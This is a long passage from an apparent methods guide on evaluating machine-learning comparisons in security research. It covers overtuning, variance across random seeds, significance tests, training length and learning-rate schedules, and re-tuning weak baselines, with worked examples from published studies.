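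To see how common overtuning is, Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the search records of seven large studies. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001. In about 60% of the remaining runs they found no overtuning, and in about 70% relative overtuning was below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, meaning that the search ended with a worse configuration than it started with. One study showed almost no overtuning, while two showed it in more than half of their runs.

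Their most detailed analysis covers 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each, on datasets of 500 to 5,000 examples. It compares a regularised linear model with a small neural network and two kinds of boosted trees, XGBoost and CatBoost. The odds of overtuning were about 3.3 times as high for the network as for the linear model, 3.8 times as high for XGBoost and 5.0 times as high for CatBoost. In two of the other studies, however, boosted trees were fairly robust and networks were more prone to overtuning.

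The same analysis estimates selection bias directly. With 500 examples and a single validation split, the best validation accuracy was too high by about 3.0 percentage points for the linear model, 4.2 for XGBoost, 4.8 for the network and 5.1 for CatBoost. Comparing these scores would have favored the network over the linear model by 1.7 points and CatBoost over the network by 0.3 points.

Moving from 500 to 5,000 examples reduced the bias by about 2.6 points, and replacing the single split with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation reduced it by about 2.8. Both changes also made overtuning rarer. Bayesian search overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts. Stopping the search early helped only a little. Schneider and colleagues also discuss reserving separate data for the final choice among the leading configurations. Lévesque (2018) had found in a study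 of SVMs on 118 datasets that this made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for the search.

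## Experiments on random seeds and repeated runs

Training the same network on the same data with the same settings can produce different scores. Repeated runs measure this random variation, but only from sources that change between runs. For example, training ten networks with different initial weights and testing them all on one split does not measure how the result depends on the split.

### Which sources vary most

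The founding study of these sources of variation, by Bouthillier and colleagues, used five deep-learning tasks: classifying small images, marking objects in photographs, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one text follows from another, and predicting how strongly a peptide binds to an immune protein. The models ranged from BERT, a pretrained language model, to a perceptron with one hidden layer. The study included no security tasks or classical classifiers.

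For each task, the researchers fixed the hyperparameters and retrained the model 200 times for each source of randomness, varying only that source. The sources were the data sample, random changes to the training images, the initial weights, dropout and the order of the examples. To vary the data, they drew training sets with replacement and tested on the examples not drawn. They also repeated three kinds of hyperparameter search 20 times each, with up to 200 trials per search. The experiments took about eight GPU-years.

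Resampling the data caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the examples. Repeating the hyperparameter search also caused about that much on average. These smaller sources are not negligible, because a source with half the variance of another still has 71% of its standard deviation. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next on public leaderboards.

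In the three classification tasks, the variation from resampling roughly matched the binomial formula for a test set of limited size. Many intrusion-detection studies use test sets so large that this part of the variation is nearly zero if the flows are independent. The training seed may then matter more than the split.

The usual practice of averaging several initial seeds on one split therefore leaves out the largest source in these experiments. It also improves the average less than one might expect. If each run has variance V and the runs' errors have correlation ρ because they share a split or a tuned configuration, the average of k runs has variance

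V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρV.

More runs shrink the first term but not the second. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred runs are about as precise as two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. When only the initial weights changed, even a hundred runs were no more precise than two complete repetitions, each with a new search. When everything except the search changed, a hundred runs matched the precision of 2 to 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task. A hundred complete repetitions took 1,070 hours, while a hundred runs with a single search took 21. A team that has time for only one search should therefore change the split, the initial weights and the data order together in each run.

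### Networks, trees and SVMs

Raste and colleagues compared networks with tree methods on four tabular datasets. They tuned each method once, then trained it with 50 model seeds on one split and with one model seed on 50 splits. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest AUC on two of the datasets. As in many security datasets, the class of interest is rare in the mortgage data, making up only 1% of the million loans.

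| Dataset and method | AUC range, 50 model seeds | AUC range, 50 splits |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope, network | 0.0061 | 0.0151 |
| Telescope, random forest | 0.0018 | 0.0142 |
| Telescope, XGBoost | 0.0045 | 0.0144 |
| Mortgages, network | 0.0096 | 0.0187 |
| Mortgages, random forest | 0.0011 | 0.0181 |
| Mortgages, XGBoost | 0.0037 | 0.0170 |

Changing the split affected every method more than changing the seed did. The split's effect was similar across methods, which differed mainly in their sensitivity to the seed. On the mortgage data, the network's range across seeds was about nine times the forest's. A forest averages hundreds of random trees, which cancels much of the randomness. Removing dropout and shuffling from the network made it vary more across seeds in most cases.

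Some classical methods give the same result on every run once the data and hyperparameters are fixed. The SVM's objective is convex, so every accurate solver reaches the same boundary apart from rounding error. The same holds for regularised logistic regression, and boosted trees are deterministic if they use every row and column for every tree. Random forests, boosted trees with subsampling, and linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent vary with the random seed.

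Fixing the seed makes a random method repeatable, but its results can still depend on the seed chosen. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a leukemia study, used three seeds for its networks but ran an RBF SVM and LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, only once, with a fixed random state. One run per split is enough for the SVM, but for LightGBM only if there is no subsampling. In *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026), a study of smells, XGBoost sampled 80% of rows and columns, and the ranking of two feature sets changed across five training seeds.

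A reported standard deviation of zero can also mislead. *Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.765 ± 0.000 for a random forest trained on all the available labelled network flows. The seeds in the main experiment chose which labelled examples a detector received, and with the full pool every seed selected the same examples. The zero therefore does not measure how much one forest differs from another.

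### Seed variation in security

Some of the largest reported seed effects come from provenance-based intrusion detectors. These systems turn a computer's audit logs into a graph of processes, files and network connections, learn what normal activity looks like, and flag deviations. In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bilot and Pasquier (2025) call the detectors' performance "extremely unstable under identical configurations". Yet most studies of these detectors report only one run, according to Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier (2026) in *PIDSMaker*.

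In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) measured the instability with attack detection precision (ADP), a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a detector finds every attack with few false alarms. On the logs of a computer called CADETS, five runs of the detector NodLink scored between 0.00 and 0.67. Forty runs of Orthrus, a graph neural network, averaged 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.35. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.21 between runs, three-quarters of the mean. The Orthrus runs all used the same training seed but differed in the seed for word2vec, the earlier step that turns file paths and command lines into numbers.

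The documentation of PIDSMaker, a shared framework for these detectors, attributes the instability partly to the usual randomness of network training and partly to the lack of attack examples in training, which means that a small change in what a detector learns as normal can greatly change what it flags. The CADETS data also contain only three attacks, so missing one lowers the score a lot. A classifier trained and tested on thousands of labelled malware files should vary much less.

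Other security measures can vary widely across seeds even when accuracy does not. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines the share of inputs for which one can prove that no small change would alter a network's answer. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points and a range of 83. The paper contrasts this with Picard's 2021 result for ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, where 50 seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a range of 0.5.

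Differentially private training adds noise to limit what a model reveals about any one training example, and this noise is a further source of randomness. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025), which used 500 seeds per model, concludes that the noise tends to increase the variation between runs, so a private method needs a larger lead to show that it is better. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) measured how much language models revealed of their training data and found that scores varied about half as much between seeds as between hyperparameter configurations. This is compatible with the smaller effect of tuning in the founding study, which compared only the best configurations from repeated searches, not all the configurations a search might try.

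### How many runs are enough

With n independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is the sample mean ± t · s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between runs and t comes from Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, t is 4.30 and the interval is about ±2.5 standard deviations. It narrows to ±1.24 for five runs, about ±0.7 for ten, and ±0.37 for thirty. The interval for three runs is so wide partly because three runs give a very poor estimate of s.

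Counting wins leads to the same conclusion. If two methods are equally good, one or the other will win on all three seeds a quarter of the time. With six seeds, one method will win on all of them about 3% of the time.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares BECON and RepNoise, two defences meant to stop people retraining open models for harmful uses. In its main results, which come from a single run, RepNoise had the lower harmful score after 20 epochs of attack. Adding two more seeds reversed the order, with three-seed means of 25.55 for BECON and 32.33 for RepNoise. But RepNoise had a standard deviation of 14.84, and the difference in means is smaller than its standard error of about 8.6, so the three seeds cast doubt on the original ranking without establishing the opposite one.

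For a planned comparison, the standard calculation for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s/gap)²,

where s is now the standard deviation of the paired differences. If the differences vary by 1 percentage point and the real gap is 0.5, n is about 32, or 34 after allowing for the fact that s has to be estimated. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs.

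Running both methods on the same splits and subtracting their scores reduces s, the standard deviation of the differences, by removing the variation the methods share. In Raste and colleagues' bike-rental data, for example, the same splits were easy or hard for all the algorithms. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5, s is also 1 point. At a correlation of 0.9, s falls to 0.45 points, and fewer than ten pairs of runs are enough to detect the same half-point gap. If the scores are uncorrelated, s rises to 1.41 points, and the team needs more than 60 runs of each method.

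Bouthillier and colleagues instead propose estimating P(A > B), the probability that method A beats method B in one paired run. They recommend a threshold of 0.75, which separated noise from typical published improvements in their tasks. For two methods with independent, normal scores and equal spread, this threshold corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations between mean scores. They calculate that 29 paired runs keep both the false positive and false negative rates at 5%.

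They also simulated how often different decision rules go wrong. Comparing single runs produced about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of the real improvements. Their own rule requires the confidence interval for P(A > B) to lie above 0.5 and its upper end to exceed 0.75. The second condition is lenient because an estimate below 0.75 can pass, such as 0.70 with an interval from 0.55 to 0.83. With 50 runs, this rule produced about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of the real improvements.

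### Reporting the best seed

Reporting the highest test score from ten seeds inflates a network's result by about 1.54 standard deviations, as picking the best of ten does in a hyperparameter search. Suppose a network and a forest have the same average AUC, and their scores vary between seeds as they did on the mortgage data, with standard deviations of roughly 0.0020 and 0.0002. Picking the best of ten seeds adds about 0.003 to the network's score and 0.0003 to the forest's. The less stable method gains more even when both use the same number of seeds, and an SVM gains nothing.

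The advantage of a lucky seed usually does not carry over to new data. Jordan (2023), cited in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found a correlation of only 3.1% between a seed's performance on one test set and on another. Certified robustness carried over better, with correlations of 96.3% and 45.5% in two comparisons. A company that needs one robust model may therefore benefit from training several with different seeds and choosing the best on validation data.

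Best-run reporting also occurs in careful security work. In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conclude that a simple neural network called Velox matches the best provenance-based detectors on five of seven datasets. The accompanying *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) directs readers to check this claim against the best ADP scores, using saved weights, because those scores indicate what a system can do at its best. Readers are to check instability separately, over five runs, and the software also prints the mean and minimum. A user who trains the detector once should expect a score closer to the mean than to the best.

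The best run can score far above the mean, as with NodLink on CADETS, where the best run scored 0.67 and the mean was 0.32. Moon and colleagues also found that using the test labels to choose the best saved version within each run raised mean ADP by 0.16 to 0.33 in their four main configurations. This was mostly because each run happened to peak at a different epoch, not because one earlier epoch was better for all of them. They ask researchers to report the number of runs, the mean, an uncertainty interval, the minimum and the maximum, and do not accept a best-of-n score alone.

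### McNemar's test compares two trained models

McNemar's test takes two trained models and one test set. It ignores every example that both get right or both get wrong. If b is the number of examples that only the first model gets wrong and c the number that only the second gets wrong, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c).

Equally accurate models should have similar b and c, so a large value is evidence of a real difference between them.

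*Deep Neural Networks based Meta-Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Sohail, Ayisha and colleagues, 2023) applies the test to an ensemble called INFUSE, which feeds the outputs of five classical classifiers and features from two autoencoders to a deep network. On one of the two test sets of NSL-KDD, an old but popular intrusion dataset, INFUSE reached 91.64% accuracy, against 82.80% for its best component, the SVM. The test gave χ² = 566.7 and p = 2.88 × 10⁻¹²⁵.

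Such a small p-value rules out luck in the choice of test records, provided those records are independent. It does not show whether the result would hold after retraining, because the networks in INFUSE start from random weights and the test would have given the same p-value whether this run was typical or the best of twenty. The test also does not correct for the unequal use of training data. The SVM was trained on 60% of that data, and the ensemble also used the other 40%. The paper also defines b and c as each model's total errors. This leaves the numerator unchanged but adds the shared errors to the denominator, so the paper's formula understates the evidence that these two particular models differ.

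Confidence intervals from resampling the test examples also leave out the variation between training seeds. In one comparison in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how evaluation choices affect neural models, the standard deviation between seeds was 5.1 times the half-width of such an interval. The interval excluded zero at first, but included it once the calculation accounted for variation between five seeds. In other comparisons in the study, the standard deviation between seeds was smaller than the half-width, so researchers have to retrain the model to learn how much variation a fixed-model test leaves out.

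Pooling runs that use the same test items can overstate statistical significance. Severo and colleagues compared Jev, a hosted decision model, with the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash on 2,000 flows under three seeds, and ran McNemar's test on all 6,000 pairs. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each flow appears three times. For attack types absent from the labelled pool, with one labelled example per category, Jev alone was right 74 times and Gemini alone 44 times, giving p = 0.007. If the three copies of each flow always behaved alike, these counts would represent only about 25 and 15 distinct flows, and p would be about 0.15. The correct p-value probably lies between the two.

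### Overlapping training sets

Researchers often compare two training procedures by running both on every fold of a cross-validation and applying a paired t-test to the differences in performance. The ordinary test assumes that these differences are independent, but any two training sets in 10-fold cross-validation share eight-ninths of their examples, so the test overstates the statistical significance of the results.

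Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2000. It replaces the usual 1/k in the variance of the mean with 1/k plus the ratio of test to training examples:

t = d̄ / √[(1/k + n_test/n_train) · s²],

where d̄ is the mean difference, s² is the variance of the differences and k is the number of splits. In 10-fold cross-validation, the bracket grows from 0.1 to 0.1 + 1/9, or 0.211. The t statistic shrinks by a factor of √(0.1/0.211) = 0.69, a loss of about 31%.

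Suppose a network beats a random forest by 0.5 points on average over ten folds, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6. The ordinary t is 2.64, above the 5% limit of 2.26. The corrected t is 1.81, so the result is no longer significant.

The correction also limits how much repeated splitting can reduce the standard error. With random 80/20 splits, n_test/n_train is 0.25, so the standard error never falls below half of s, however many splits the team uses. If s is 1 point, a gap of 0.5 points never gives a t above 1. The 34 runs calculated above would each need new data, because reshuffles of one dataset are not independent. The correction is approximate because it assumes that the correlation between splits equals the share of data held out for testing. But ignoring the overlap assumes a correlation of zero, which is clearly worse.

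### Several datasets

Researchers need more than one dataset to show that neural networks generally detect attacks better than random forests. Demšar recommended in 2006 that they treat each dataset as one observation and use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare two methods or the Friedman test to compare several. The Wilcoxon test ranks the score differences between the two methods by size, then checks whether the ranks favor one method. Repeated runs on one dataset give a more reliable score for that dataset, but they do not count as extra observations.

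Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers typically use only three to five datasets, which leaves these tests with little power. The exact two-sided Wilcoxon test needs at least six datasets to reach the 5% level. With five, the p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, even if one method wins on all of them.

With few datasets, they point to an alternative that Dror and colleagues proposed in 2017, which tests each dataset separately, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the new method only if it improves on every dataset. This requirement becomes very strict as the number of datasets grows, and Demšar's approach is then the better choice.

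Reporting each computer's results separately also shows reversals that an average would hide. Moon and colleagues ran each detector forty times per computer. Orthrus led Velox by 0.28 to 0.18 on one computer, CADETS, but Velox led by 0.42 to 0.27 on another, THEIA. Judging by the published intervals, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors on THEIA but only about 1.8 on CADETS, so even forty runs do not clearly settle which detector is better on CADETS. Both computers come from the same research programme, so they are weaker evidence about other networks than two unrelated datasets would be.

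### When a small gap is the finding

A non-significant difference does not show that two methods perform equally well, because a comparison based on three noisy runs will miss almost any difference. A researcher who wants to show that a random forest performs as well as a network needs an equivalence test.

The usual equivalence test is TOST (two one-sided tests). The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice, such as 0.5 points of recall at a fixed false-positive rate. One test checks whether the data rule out a network lead of 0.5 points or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a forest lead of that size. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5.

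Suppose the network leads by 0.1 points on average and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. With ten independent runs, the 90% interval is −0.13 to 0.33, so the methods are equivalent within the margin. With three runs and the same average and standard deviation, the interval is −0.57 to 0.77, and the researcher can claim neither a difference nor equivalence.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, based on how the detector will be used. In a network with ten million benign flows a day, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate changes the number of false alarms by 10,000 a day, so a margin of 0.5 percentage points would be far too wide.

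## Experiments on training length

A paper may train every network for ten epochs and describe this as equal treatment. But training updates the weights once per batch, so the number of updates depends on the size of the dataset:

updates = epochs × training examples / batch size.

With batches of 128, ten epochs give about 313 updates on 4,000 malware samples and about 195,000 on 2.5 million network flows. The same ten-epoch limit could stop one network before it has learned much and let another run long after it has stopped improving.

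Epochs are not a common unit across software. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained language models to write safer code, using 54 examples per programming language. Three of the models trained for five epochs. Gemini 2.0 Flash converged poorly in five, so it trained for 30. The listed batch sizes imply 1,620 updates for Gemini and 135 for GPT-4.1, but the true numbers may be closer because the platforms define epochs differently.

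### Too few examples or too few updates

At a fixed number of epochs, a network trained on a small dataset has fewer examples to learn from and gets fewer updates. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) separated these two effects in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. They fine-tuned the large version of BERT on three language tasks, each cut down to 1,000 training examples, with 25 seeds per setting. A run counted as failed if it did no better than always guessing the most common class. Three epochs in batches of 16 gave about 188 updates, and many more runs failed than on the full datasets. The researchers then trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many updates as the full datasets would have given (about 690, 1,600 and 19,600). The failures disappeared on two tasks and fell to a single run on the third. Scores were still lower than with the full data, so the shortage of examples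 hurt performance but did not cause the failures.

In the failed runs, almost no gradient reached the lower layers, and the training loss stayed near ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss a two-class model gets by guessing. The standard recipe omitted a correction in the Adam optimiser that makes the first steps smaller. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) also found that longer training can make up for the missing correction.

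Mosbach and colleagues then compared the standard three epochs with a new recipe of 20 epochs plus the correction, again over 25 seeds:

| Task and measure | Recipe | Mean | Standard deviation | Best seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 3 epochs | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 |
| RTE, accuracy | 20 epochs | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC, F1 | 3 epochs | 84.0 | 3.9 | 91.2 |
| MRPC, F1 | 20 epochs | 90.3 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
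| CoLA, correlation | 3 epochs | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 |
| CoLA, correlation | 20 epochs | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

On RTE, always guessing the more common answer gives 53% accuracy, and the standard recipe scored below that on average. The new recipe raised mean scores by 6 to 17 points, but the best seeds gained only 0.5 to 3.6. A team that reports only its best seed could therefore miss how poorly the standard recipe performs on average. The gains cannot be attributed to training length alone, because the new recipe also changed the optimiser.

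None of these tasks comes from security, but some security results raise the same question. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that a multilayer perceptron did clearly worse than a random forest and XGBoost, and attributed this to a lack of training data, with only 50 samples in each time period. That may be right, but with batches of 32, an epoch on 50 samples is only two updates, so the network may also have been trained for too few updates. Training it for longer on the same 50 samples would help distinguish between these explanations.

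In *DeepWeave* (2026), a study of intrusion detection on the CIC-IDS2018 dataset, the neural baseline had a macro-F1 of 0.632 with 50 labelled examples per attack class, and a random forest had 0.884. The network's best score was 0.869, with 10,000 examples per class. If it trained for the same number of epochs each time, it got about 200 times as many updates in the larger run, which may explain some of its improvement. But a lack of updates probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because even in the larger run the network scored below the forest trained on 50 examples per class.

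Short training runs can also be enough. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) fine-tuned three language models on each of five datasets of vulnerable code, and training converged within one epoch. The models had already learned much about code in pretraining, and one epoch over a large collection of functions contains many updates.

### The zero-day study

A comparison that varied the length directly is Abri, Siami-Namini and colleagues (2019), in *The Performance of Machine and Deep Learning Classifiers in Detecting Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. Despite the title, the data are malware and legitimate files, 138,047 in all, with 52 features each. The researchers scored 34 classifiers by 10-fold cross-validation. A random forest came first with 99.51% accuracy. They trained one network, with layers of 100, 50 and 1 units, for five different lengths. The numbers of updates here follow from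 its batch size of 100:

| Epochs | Updates | Network accuracy | Forest's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,200 | 98.95% | 0.56 |
| 50 | 62,000 | 99.24% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 124,000 | 99.28% | 0.23 |
| 200 | 248,000 | 99.33% | 0.18 |
| 400 | 497,000 | 99.29% | 0.22 |

If the study had stopped at five epochs, the forest's lead would have been three times as large as it was at 200. The drop at 400 epochs is smaller than the standard deviation between folds, so it could be noise.

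The forest's remaining lead of 0.18 points amounts to about 250 files and is probably not due to chance. If the two methods' fold scores are uncorrelated, Nadeau and Bengio's corrected t is about 4, above the 5% critical value of 2.26. The forest also didn't win by having more configurations to choose from, because the study scored 20 networks and only three forests.

The experiments by Abri and colleagues don't show that forests are better than well-tuned networks at this task. They varied the networks' layers and batch size but did not tune the learning rate or use early stopping, and they varied training length for only one network layout. They hardly tuned the forests either, changing only the number of trees. A kernel SVM produced no result after several hours.

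Training length also complicates the paper's comparison of shallow and deep networks. Networks with one hidden layer averaged 99.21%, and deeper networks trained for five epochs averaged 98.90%. But the single-layer networks used the library's default settings, which currently allow up to 200 epochs. The deeper network in the table had caught up after 50 epochs.

### A schedule has a planned length

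Most modern recipes lower the learning rate during training, and many need to know the final length from the start. The popular cosine schedule sets the learning rate at step t of a run of T steps to

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)).

Halfway through training, the learning rate is still about half its maximum. In a run planned to end at that point, it would already have fallen to its minimum.

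Stopping a long training schedule early can give much lower accuracy than completing a short one. In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using cosine learning-rate schedules of different lengths. Runs planned for 60, 100 and 200 epochs reached 94.55%, 94.98% and 95.49% accuracy. The 200-epoch runs took about 108 epochs to pass 90%, so a researcher who stopped one at epoch 60 would have had a network below 90%, compared with 94.55% from a run planned for 60. By the cosine formula, the learning rate at epoch 60 was about 0.079 in the 200-epoch runs and 0.0001 in the 60-epoch runs.

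Planning a longer run also works better than extending a finished one. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) notes that resuming training after a cosine schedule has ended gives worse results than using a schedule of the full length. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) finds theoretically that the cosine schedule should end exactly when training does, which agrees with earlier experiments on language models.

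Stopping training early can also change the ranking of two networks. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that a method that tolerates a high learning rate can lead while the rate is high, but another can gain more when the rate decays late in training.

In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the researchers planned three-epoch runs with a cosine learning-rate schedule. They stopped the full-size runs by hand when the loss had largely levelled off, and reported results from the first two epochs. Ignoring the brief warmup, the learning rate was still 75% of its peak after one epoch and 25% after two. A loss that is flat at a high learning rate may fall again when the rate drops, so the plateau is weak evidence that training had finished.

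Some learning-rate schedules avoid the problem. One common type keeps the rate constant for about 90% of the run and then lowers it quickly, so a researcher can save the network at several points and finish each copy with its own short decay. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) removed the final decay and instead averaged the network's recent weights, using a rate that was either constant or roughly proportional to 1/√t. They trained two small language models on up to 32 times the amount of text that a common scaling rule recommends. A single run came close to separately tuned cosine runs at almost every length they checked, whereas the intermediate networks from a long cosine run were clearly worse.

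### When classical methods stop

In boosted trees, the closest counterpart to epochs is the number of rounds of adding trees. Too few rounds underfit and too many can overfit. A random forest, by contrast, only needs enough trees. In the zero-day study, ten trees gave 99.45%, and 50 and 100 both gave 99.51%.

The solver for a linear SVM or logistic regression moves step by step towards the single best solution. It stops when its progress falls below a tolerance or when it reaches an iteration limit. If it stops at the limit, the reported score may come from an unfinished fit. The defaults below come from the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, for *LinearSVC*, *LogisticRegression*, *HistGradientBoostingClassifier* and *MLPClassifier*.

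| Classifier | Default limit | Default rule for stopping sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 1,000 iterations | tolerance of 0.0001 |
| Logistic regression | 100 iterations | tolerance of 0.0001 |
| Boosted trees | 100 rounds | above 10,000 examples, no improvement on a held-out 10% for 10 rounds |
| Multilayer perceptron | 200 epochs | training loss improves by less than 0.0001 for 10 epochs |

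A higher iteration limit doesn't always make a classifier converge. A bug report on GitHub shows a convergence warning for a linear SVM with a limit of 10,000 iterations.

Early stopping can end boosted-tree training before the default limit of 100 rounds, but it can't extend training past that limit. For 2.5 million flows, 100 rounds may well be too few. A paper could train a network for 195,000 updates, keep its best epoch, and compare it with a single boosted-tree model that stopped at the default limit. The network would have an unfair advantage even if the researchers chose its best epoch on validation data.

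How quickly a solver converges also depends on the scale of the features. Two of scikit-learn's logistic regression solvers are guaranteed to converge quickly only if the features have roughly the same scale. In the zero-day study, standardising the features raised logistic regression from 30.28% to 97.51% and the linear SVM from 84.51% to 97.61%. Always guessing the larger class would have scored 70%, so 30.28% is not a fair baseline. Unfinished fits are a likely cause of the lower scores, but perhaps not the only one, because the forest also rose, from 97.04% to 99.51%, and rescaling hardly affects trees. The two sets of runs may therefore have differed in something else, such as how the researchers drew the folds.

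### Choosing when to stop

A fixed training length is easy to report and repeat, and it works well for comparing versions of the same network. *Cyber-JEV* (2026) trained all the main variants of its vulnerable-code detector for three full epochs with the same optimiser and cosine schedule. Across five seeds, the AUC ranged from 0.795 to 0.820, with a mean of 0.805. The network chosen on validation data scored 0.820. Choosing it that way is legitimate, but it took five training runs, and a baseline whose results also vary randomly should get the same number.

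Between a network and a boosted-tree model, no fixed number means the same thing for both. Early stopping adapts the length to each method. The usual version has a "patience" of p epochs: training ends when the validation score has not improved for p epochs in a row, and the researcher keeps the best network so far. A small patience can end training because of noise. Suppose the network is still improving, but so slowly that noise in the validation score hides it. If the noise is independent between epochs, the chance that none of the next p epochs beats the best of the first t is

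t/(t + p).

After ten epochs, the probability that training would stop is 83% with a patience of two, 67% with five, and 33% with twenty. Early stopping also works badly with a cosine schedule, because it can end the run before the learning rate has fallen. In a very short run, it may have no effect. The vulnerability study with three planned epochs set a patience of two, which could not have shortened the run if the researchers scored the network once per epoch.

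Methods in the same comparison often stop training for different reasons. *From Flows to Words* (2025), an intrusion-detection study, limited logistic regression and the SVM to about 500 iterations, used 300 to 600 trees for boosting, and stopped the multilayer perceptron according to its validation F1. The study describes its settings as "kept modest for fairness", but only the network's stopping rule used a detection score. Boosted trees could have used the same rule, and the researchers could have checked that the linear solvers had converged.

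Training to convergence is the natural choice for a linear SVM, since C already controls overfitting. It is riskier for networks, because a network that fits every training label also fits the wrong ones. However, Mosbach and colleagues found no drop in validation accuracy on RTE even when the training loss was as low as 0.00001. The default perceptron in scikit-learn also stops based on its training loss. According to the parameter description on OpenML, an archive of machine-learning experiments, turning on early stopping sets aside 10% of the training data for validation. On a small malware dataset, losing that data might outweigh the benefit of a better stopping point.

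Learning curves, which plot the score or loss during training, can show which of these problems occurred. If the validation score is still rising at the last epoch, training probably stopped too early. If the training loss stays at about 0.69 on a balanced two-class task, the run has failed, and its score is little evidence about the method. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the network is overfitting. With a cosine schedule, the curve of one run can't show what a shorter run would have scored, so researchers need the final scores of several runs planned for different lengths.

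Classical solvers also have learning curves. Version 1.9 of scikit-learn, released in June 2026, has an experimental feature that can record a score after every iteration for a few methods. In the release notes' example, a logistic regression's score rises from 0.02 after the first iteration to 0.27 after the fourth and is flat at 0.333 by the sixtieth, so the default limit of 100 iterations is enough here. If the score were still rising at 100, the baseline would need more iterations before it was compared with a network.

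## Tests of claimed gains against better-tuned baselines

A researcher who doubts a neural network's reported lead over a baseline can keep the network's published score, tune the baseline properly, and check whether the network still scores higher. This takes less work because nobody has to retrain the network. But the network keeps whatever settings its designers gave it, so the new comparison may favour the baseline. If the baseline wins, the original evidence for the network was too weak, but that result doesn't establish which method would win if both had the same search budget.

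### An SVM tuned in ten minutes

In *Easy over Hard*, Fu and Menzies (2017) ran such a test on a software engineering problem. Other researchers had trained a CNN to predict whether two questions on Stack Overflow, a programming forum, are duplicates, directly linked, indirectly linked or unrelated ("isolated"). They reported an overall F1 of 0.841 for the CNN, against 0.656 for an SVM that also used word vectors as input. The CNN took 14 hours to train.

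Fu and Menzies tuned four hyperparameters of the SVM: C between 1 and 50, the kernel (linear, polynomial, RBF or sigmoid), γ between 0 and 1, and a constant that only the polynomial and sigmoid kernels use. Their search method was differential evolution, which works as follows:

1. Draw 40 random configurations, ten for each hyperparameter. Train an SVM with each one and record its F1 on tuning data held out from training.
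2. Take one configuration and build a challenger to it. Pick three others, a, b and c, at random, and give the challenger the value a + f × (b − c) for most of its numerical hyperparameters, where f is a fixed factor. The rest keep their old values.
3. Score the challenger, and replace the old configuration if the challenger is better.
4. Go through all 40 configurations in this way, and repeat until no challenger wins.
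5. Return the best configuration.

For example, if f is 0.8 and the three configurations have C values of 10, 30 and 20, the challenger's C value is 10 + 0.8 × (30 − 20) = 18. Early in the search the configurations are far apart, so b − c is large and the challengers cover a wide range of values. As the surviving configurations converge on good values, the steps shrink.

Fu and Menzies kept the CNN study's division into 6,400 training pairs and 1,600 test pairs, with equal numbers from each class. They repeated the search ten times, each time with a different tenth of the training pairs as tuning data, and averaged the ten test scores. The F1 scores were:

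| Class | Original SVM | CNN | Tuned SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 0.663 | 0.898 | 0.878 |
| Direct link | 0.488 | 0.824 | 0.841 |
| Indirect link | 0.873 | 0.805 | 0.969 |
| Isolated | 0.600 | 0.849 | 0.909 |
| Overall | 0.656 | 0.841 | 0.899 |

Tuning raised the SVM's overall F1 by 0.243, more than the CNN's original lead of 0.185. Tuning, training and testing together took 10 minutes.

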